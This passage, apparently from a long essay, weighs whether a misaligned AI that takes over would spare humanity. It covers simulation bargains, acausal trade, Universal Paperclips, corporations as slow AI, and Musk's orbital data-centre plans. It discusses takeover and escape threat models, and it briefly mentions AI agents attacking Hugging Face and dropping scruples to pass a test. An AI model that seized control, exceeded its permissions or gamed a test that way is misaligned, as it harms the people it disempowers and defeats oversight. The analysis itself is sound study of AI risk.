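Matolcsi's proposal supposes that another human civilisation, perhaps in another branch of a universe that keeps splitting, builds a safe superintelligence and settles many galaxies. It then runs realistic simulations of worlds like ours in which a misaligned AI has just taken over. If the simulated AI makes a binding change to its own code so that it will never harm the people on Earth, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If the AI refuses, they stop it but do not punish it, so that it has no reason to treat the offer as a threat.

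An AI that had just taken over our world could not be sure whether it was in such a simulation. Let q be the probability it gives to this, R the reward for mercy, and L what mercy would cost it in the real world. An AI that wants as many planets as possible should spare people if

q × R > (1 − q) × L

With a reward of ten planets and a loss of one, this holds when q is above 1/11, or about 9%. If mercy also delays the AI's expansion, L could be several galaxies, and the simulators would have to offer far more. Matolcsi thinks they could have the resources to do so. He traces the idea to a message that Rolf Nelson posted on the SL4 list in 2007, and notes that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discusses it under the name "anthropic capture".

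A related proposal, acausal trade, doesn't require simulations. Two parties who can never communicate each do something the other wants, because each predicts that the other will do the same. For example, people who survived in one branch might build paperclips there in return for an AI sparing people in another. In another version, an agent should treat its own choice as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose, which gives it a reason to be kind to the weak in the hope that others are too. Christiano thinks such reasons could matter when keeping people alive would take so few of an AI's resources. Soares wrote that the last version had always seemed like "mumbojumbo" to him.

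In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Soares made three main objections. The first is that very few branches may contain both the same people and a good outcome. If our survival depended on 75 independent coin tosses all landing the right way, only one branch in 2⁷⁵ would succeed, or about one in 4 × 10²². Fifteen billion galaxies like ours contain fewer stars than that, so the survivors could not rescue even one star system in every failed branch if they gave everything they owned. The second is that civilisations which split off from ours much earlier may have done better, but they would have vast numbers of other doomed populations to save and little reason to choose us. The third is that others may make the AI a better offer. An AI that wants staples, for instance, might offer to make paperclips in its own branch if the paperclip maximiser makes staples here.

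Greenblatt answered the first objection with an example about Soares himself. Suppose Soares's work lowers the chance of an AI takeover by one in ten billion. A single quantum event before his birth could have decided whether he or someone else was born. That one event can therefore change the odds by one in ten billion, vastly more than one in 2⁷⁵. Even an event ten years ago that gave him one extra week of work would change them by about one in ten trillion. Soares largely accepted this for changes that begin decades earlier, but not for the last moments before a takeover, when people can already hear the machines' factories coming.

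This answer rules out the most extreme figure but doesn't show that the rewards would be large enough. Greenblatt admitted that if only one branch in ten billion survived, its people would struggle to provide them. But he guessed that evolved species might control about half of all resources across these worlds, and that many of them would give up a little to prevent exterminations. Even if their share were only a thousandth, he thought it would probably be enough.

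The remaining objections are harder to answer. The simulators might want something else, such as uploads for a zoo, and the AI would have to guess what. One reader noted that nobody alive today can bind their future selves to run the simulations. Matolcsi agreed, but he thought people would usually keep a solemn promise that cost them only a hundred-millionth of their wealth. Another reader argued that the AI would not know whether they would keep it, but that a 50% chance would be enough. Matolcsi also accepted that the AI might dismiss the idea, as many shrewd people would if a stranger asked them to give up a real planet for an imaginary reward. These proposals give an indifferent machine a possible reason to spare people, but nobody knows how much weight it would give that reason, and Greenblatt himself wrote that it would be "totally insane" to depend on it.

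### Whether human writing makes concern likelier

Language models learn from text by people who mostly disapprove of killing, and developers then reward the models for being considerate. Christiano thinks this gives them at least as good a chance of acquiring some kindness as evolution gave people. Humans are the only minds of comparable intelligence anyone has been able to examine, and he estimates that they would spend more than a millionth of their resources on protecting weaker creatures. He argues that it would be surprising if AI systems cared a million times less.

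Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would come to value something just because it had read about it. They suspect that the human habit of caring a little about almost anything comes from peer pressure and a tribal past. They add that if an AI did absorb its values this way, it would need some bias towards what people like, or it would care about Hell as much as Heaven.

The human example is also less reassuring than Christiano suggests. People pay to protect endangered species, but they also kill tens of billions of farm animals a year, because their liking for meat outweighs their concern for the animals. The agents that attacked Hugging Face likewise set aside their moral scruples to pass a test. Both examples are consistent with Christiano's claim, which is only that slight concern will prevail when mercy requires almost no sacrifice, since those agents thought they would have to give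 up a great deal by holding back.

Competition might also erode any kindness the first AIs had. If AIs keep building new AIs, those that spend nothing on people have a slight advantage. Christiano regards this pressure as trivial when kindness takes a trillionth of an AI's resources, but it would matter in a race where keeping people alive meant pausing to build shelters for them.

Training on human text probably makes complete indifference to people less likely, since a model that has learned so much about them has more opportunities to acquire preferences about them. It is much less clear whether those preferences would be kind, or whether they would survive as the system redesigned itself. Experiments on today's models cannot settle this, because none of these models can take over the world and spare people while giving up almost nothing.

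### Survival without control

If a machine's slight concern for people does save them, they may live comfortably but never again decide anything important. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes this as a likely future if developers stay on their current course. The machines would be short of matter and computing power but not of advanced technology, so they could give people an excellent standard of living with a tiny share of the universe and keep the rest.

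Nobody in this debate considers it a good result if a misaligned machine merely keeps people alive. Yudkowsky and Soares say it would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale if humanity ended up in a terrarium when it could have filled the stars with life. Christiano says he cares about humanity building a flourishing civilisation, not just about whether people die, and that the risk of billions of deaths is unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%. Greenblatt thinks that even a large change in his estimate should make little difference to what people do now.

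Shulman nevertheless thinks the difference between death and survival matters a great deal to what people are told. Soares cares most about what happens to the universe as a whole, whereas most people care more about whether they and their families will live. Shulman argued that if a takeover might well leave people alive, telling them it will almost certainly kill them is deceptive, as it would be for climate activists to claim that missing the next emissions target will kill everyone. Soares rejected the charge. He had set out to explain what an indifferent machine would do, and he believed that every plausible future for humanity under such a machine was one he would call death.

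## Public reception and the charge that the scenarios mislead

Shulman and Soares disagreed about what to tell the public. Many people first meet the argument as a story about paperclips. It reached readers outside specialist circles in 2014, when Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a surprise hit. That August, Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter and wrote that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. According to The Liberati's *Tech and the future part two* (2026), a personal blog post, the book deeply influenced Musk and Sam Altman, both of whom helped found OpenAI in 2015.

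The example spread easily because it takes one sentence to tell, but the short version usually replaces Bostrom's unspecified design mistake with an order to make paperclips. In the blog's typical retelling, the superintelligence "is given the task to manufacture paperclips". Musk gave a similar example in a 2017 Vanity Fair interview, of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and covers the Earth with strawberry fields.

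### A game about making paperclips

The game designer Frank Lantz, who teaches at New York University, released *Universal Paperclips* in October 2017. He had expected it to take a weekend, but it took nine months. About 450,000 people played it in the first 11 days, and 50 Years of Text Games' *2017* puts the later total at two million.

The player plays as the AI. At first, each click makes one paperclip. The player sells the clips, buys wire, and soon buys machines that make clips automatically. Further growth requires computing power, which people grant only as far as they trust the AI. The player can earn 20 points of trust by curing baldness and 12 by achieving world peace. GamesBeat's *This paper clip sim will cause your next existential crisis* observes that such feats feel like boxes to tick on the way to more paperclips.

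Once the AI has enough trust, it releases hypnotic drones and takes control of humanity. In the second stage, other drones strip the Earth for metal, and solar farms power the factories. In the third, self-copying probes spread through space and turn all the matter in the universe into about 3 × 10⁵⁵ paperclips.

Players discover instrumental goals for themselves. They want money, computers and trust because these make the paperclip counter rise faster. They also see why good behaviour can be poor evidence of good aims, since the AI does people real favours while it needs their permission.

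Most retellings leave out value drift, a problem the game introduces in its third stage. Probes are more efficient if the player gives them more independence, but some then abandon the goal of making paperclips and attack the rest. In one playthrough shown in 50 Years of Text Games, the AI had lost 5.9 octillion of its 77.6 octillion probes this way, or about 8%. Gans argued that a paperclip machine would not switch on a helper it couldn't control, but players usually accept the losses because the loyal probes multiply fast enough to make up for them.

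Yudkowsky praised Lantz's game Universal Paperclips for helping people understand what it is like to be something very unlike a human. Lantz was at least as interested in the players, whom he described as intelligent people who become "completely and utterly entranced by this arbitrary goal". The experience makes the orthogonality thesis easier to believe, but it is not quite an example of it, because people play for fun or to put off work, and they eventually stop. The game is also not evidence about whether a takeover is feasible, because Lantz wrote the rules so that the hypnotic drones work.

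### Corporations as slow AI

Many reviewers thought the game was about money. Vice described clicker games in general as a "ready-made satire of materialist avarice". *Bostrom's Basilisk*, an essay from the digital-art organisation Rhizome, repeats the view that the thought experiment is "a horror story about accumulation" and criticises Bostrom for never examining the economic system behind the race to build AI.

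In December 2017, two science-fiction writers turned this reading into an argument. Ted Chiang made his in a BuzzFeed essay, which New Savanna's *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses* (2022) quotes at length. He had found it odd that people imagined AIs clever enough to solve any problem but unable to step back and ask whether they were doing the right thing, until he realised that corporations already behave this way. The people who run them can presumably reflect, but capitalism does not reward them for it. Chiang concluded that billionaires expect a superintelligence to stop at nothing because that is how they run their companies.

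In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig, Charles Stross called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs. He argued that whatever a company sells, it also has a hidden paperclip goal of revenue, because a company without revenue goes bust or a bigger one takes it over. His main example was the car industry. Cars need roads, fuel and favourable laws, so car makers pay lobbyists to get them. He described car makers and the oil, road-building and insurance businesses as a paperclip-maximising ecosystem that kills about 1.25 million people a year.

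Boing Boing (2017) agreed with both writers. O'Reilly's *Maximizing paper clips* cites Stross and argues that the real danger comes when such systems work properly, because they are "maximizing the wrong function".

The comparison illustrates how an organisation can understand what people want and still not act on it, which critics of the paperclip story often find hard to believe. *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018), by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, gives the example of Facebook, where every employee knows that people enjoy seeing their friends in person, but the company has no incentive to act on this.

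The comparison between companies and paperclip maximisers works less well for a machine that no longer needs people. A company that killed all its customers would have no revenue. In a MetaFilter discussion of Stross's talk, *Dude you broke the future*, one participant objected that corporations have to respond to society and to other corporations, while a paperclip maximiser's goal involves nobody else. Companies also depend on staff who can resign, and courts can break them up. Stross himself noted that the typical life of a large American company had fallen from 60 years in the 1950s to less than 20. These limits help to explain why no company has turned the Earth into its product, and a superintelligence with its own robots would not face them.

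Chiang went further and argued that the fear of superintelligence reflects something about technologists and not a real threat. Alexander accepts the resemblance but rejects this conclusion. He writes that fusion power plants would resemble stars, but that this is no reason to think nobody will ever build one. He also points out that the worry began with Bostrom, at Oxford, and Yudkowsky, and that Silicon Valley took it up later, so the habits of billionaires can't explain its origin.

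Several of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, since Chiang was writing mainly about capitalism. One of them combined the two positions, arguing that the most likely builder of a superintelligence is a company that needs to make money, so commercial pressure is itself a large part of the risk from AI. This is the most useful form of the comparison, because what a company rewards its AI for doing affects the goals it learns.

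### Whether the stories help or hurt

Chiang remarked that the scenario "sounds absurd to most people". The psychologist Steven Pinker objected to the stories on these grounds in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He argued that they require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and a machine that can rewire brains but misunderstands a simple order. Yann LeCun, who pioneered methods behind today's AI, argued in a 2019 online debate that only extraordinarily stupid engineers would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. Stuart Russell replied that even a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off.

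Pinker and LeCun have a good case against the popular version, in which someone tells an AI to make paperclips and forgets to set a limit. Their objections are much weaker against Yudkowsky's version, in which the goal is an accident of training. People who use the popular version to warn about AI may be losing readers over a detail their argument does not depend on.

The short version is also dated, because it suggests a programmer typing a goal into a machine that takes every word literally, whereas today's language models usually understand what people mean. Rhizome doubted that an AI capable of such elaborate plans would fail to interpret its creators' intentions, and Amodei criticised the same picture when he complained about single narrow goals. Defenders' best evidence comes from experiments on trained systems, such as the CoinRun agent, but someone who knows only the paperclip story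 would not think to look there.

Other critics say stories about the end of the world distract people from the harm AI does now. Chiang was far more worried about the concentration of power in Google, Facebook and Amazon. In 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. The researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender and two colleagues criticised the letter on these grounds. They wanted people to focus on the exploitation of workers, data taken without consent and the growing power of a few companies.

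The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi used survey experiments with about 10,800 people to test whether talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence that ordinary readers can worry about both, but weaker evidence about legislators and charities, who have to divide limited time and money. The experiments did not compare the paperclip scenario with other accounts of catastrophe, so they cannot show which persuades people best.

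A vivid story can also make a long chain of events seem more likely than it is. Stross complained that the usual story of runaway AI has many places where "and then a miracle happens" would fit. Good storytelling can hide such gaps. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although an invasion followed by a break cannot be more likely than a break for any reason.

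Yudkowsky has used this experiment to warn people who forecast disasters. He also warns against the opposite mistake of dividing an event into many steps and giving each a modest probability. In 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver split Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. With a 50% chance at each stage, Trump's overall chance came to about 2%, but he won the nomination the next year. A candidate who gets through the early stages is probably stronger than expected and should have better odds in the later ones.

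In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares told a detailed story about an AI called Sable that escapes and takes over. Alexander, who shares much of their concern, wrote in his review that this part read like needlessly dramatic science fiction. In the comments on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, one reader defended the book's central idea with its comparison to evolution and did not mention Sable. People can test that comparison against their own wishes without having to picture a takeover.

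### The Dyson sphere becomes an ambition

Stross joked in 2017 that Musk's companies would turn the whole planet into solar panels if that gave shareholders a better return. In the same year, Musk warned that an AI built to pick strawberries could cover the world in strawberry fields. By 2026, he was describing capturing the Sun's energy for AI as a goal.

On 2 February 2026, Musk announced that his rocket company SpaceX had acquired his AI company xAI. In a memo quoted by Cosmic Log (2026), he proposed launching a million satellites as data centres. He called this a first step towards a Kardashev II civilisation, one that can "harness the sun's full power". The term comes from the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who classified civilisations by how much energy they use. Fortune (2026) also quotes the phrase "scaling to make a sentient sun" from the announcement. Musk also said on the All-In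 podcast that he expects AI to harvest all of the Sun's energy eventually.

Gizmodo reports that Altman guessed in a podcast interview that "a lot of the world gets covered in data centers over time", and suggested that space might be a better place for them. According to Grist, he has also proposed a Dyson sphere of data centres around the Sun. The Daily Grail's *Future Slop* took his remarks as evidence that the people running the world are "completely detached from reality".

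Altman became more cautious after Musk announced plans for data centers in space. Fox Business' *Altman calls Musk's space data center plans 'ridiculous'* reports that he considered the idea ridiculous for now but expected it to make sense one day. His reasons were the price of launches and the difficulty of repairing a broken chip in orbit.

### Data centres in orbit

In November 2025, SpaceX launched a test satellite carrying an AI server for the start-up Starcloud, and Fortune reported that a Google prototype could follow in 2027. The News International's *Elon musk details SpaceX's plan for AI Data Centers in space* (2026) describes a June 2026 video in which Musk said that a factory for AI satellites should be running by the end of 2027.

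On 25 November 2026, the Federal Communications Commission, which assigns radio frequencies in the United States, approved SpaceX's request for Starmind, a constellation of up to a million satellites. The commission found that the project would advance "American leadership in space and artificial intelligence", according to *SpaceX “Starmind” Constellation* (David, 2026).

SpacePolicyOnline's *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) reports that SpaceX must launch one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. If it only just met each deadline, it would launch about 365 satellites a day from 2035 to 2038 and nearly 700 a day after that. Objectors fear collisions, damage to the atmosphere as old satellites burn up, and a ruined night sky for astronomers. The FCC ruled that effects on astronomy and the environment are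 outside its jurisdiction.

*Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, by Forethought, a research group with no commercial interest in satellites, finds that space-based data centers are more practical than they sound. A solar panel in a suitable orbit produces three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on the ground. Cooling should account for only 2–5% of total costs, although this estimate assumes radiators more efficient than any yet used on this scale.

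The price of launches matters most. Launching a kilogram now costs about $1,500. Forethought calculates that solar power in orbit would cost the same as off-grid power on Earth if launches cost about $250 per kilogram, and would be cheaper than any current source on Earth at about $50. Failed chips are also a serious problem, because technicians could not replace them. If 9% fail each year, about 38% will have failed after five years. Forethought thinks orbital data centres are unlikely to provide a meaningful share of computing power before 2030, unless AI itself transforms the economy first. It considers it credible that much, perhaps most, of the new capacity built in the 2030s could be in space.

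In *Starmind*, Canales (2026) expects no more than a pilot fleet. SpaceX has said its goal needs thousands of launches a year. That goal depends on Starship, a rocket that has reached orbit only twice and for which regulators have approved or cleared about 145 launches a year. Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that petitioned the FCC in the case.

Even the full constellation would be far smaller than a Dyson swarm. If each satellite had 1,000 square metres of panels, a million of them would cover 1,000 square kilometres. That is less than a hundred-thousandth of the area of the Earth's disc, too little to dim the sunlight noticeably. The panels would intercept about 1.4 × 10¹² W, and the fleet would have to double about 48 times to capture the Sun's whole output.

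### Whether the ambition supports the scenario

Some people see these plans as a step towards the scenario. A reader of Forethought's assessment imagined robots looking after data centres that had unlimited energy and "no real way to shut them down". The plans also weaken one reason for dismissing the Dyson-sphere story, which is that a machine would need a bizarre goal to start building a swarm. No company wants a universe full of paperclips, but the head of a large AI company does want to use the Sun's full power, so a machine could start building a swarm because its owners had asked for one.

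The reader's worry about control is premature, because an orbital fleet would depend on Earth for new chips. If the supply stopped and 9% of the remaining chips failed each year, the fleet would lose half of its chips in a little over seven years. The worry would become more serious if machines also ran the chip factories and rockets.

The plans are arguably irrelevant because the danger depends on what the builders care about, not on who first had the idea. A civilisation able to enclose the Sun could already have destroyed life on Earth with smaller projects. Without some protection, people would probably have been killed by the waste heat or mining from earlier industry. If they were still alive when construction began, something must have been protecting them, and it would probably continue to do so. This is a good reason to look for the danger earlier than the Dyson sphere, but a protection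 that had survived smaller projects might still fail when keeping it required the builders to give up sunlight.

Musk's and Altman's remarks give modest support to the claim that many goals favour gathering energy. Musk says he wants to understand the universe and spread consciousness to the stars, while Altman wants enough computing power for AI, and both goals lead them to talk about the Sun. But they are two people in the same business, and their plans are not evidence of what goals training would give a machine. People who built a Dyson swarm would also want to keep living on Earth, so they would have good reason to leave a gap for its sunlight.

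Forethought's speculation about very fast growth suggests a more immediate problem. If advanced AI made industry expand rapidly, companies might burn the Earth's oil and gas first, because that could be quicker than launching solar panels. Industry would then move into space only after a huge expansion on the ground.
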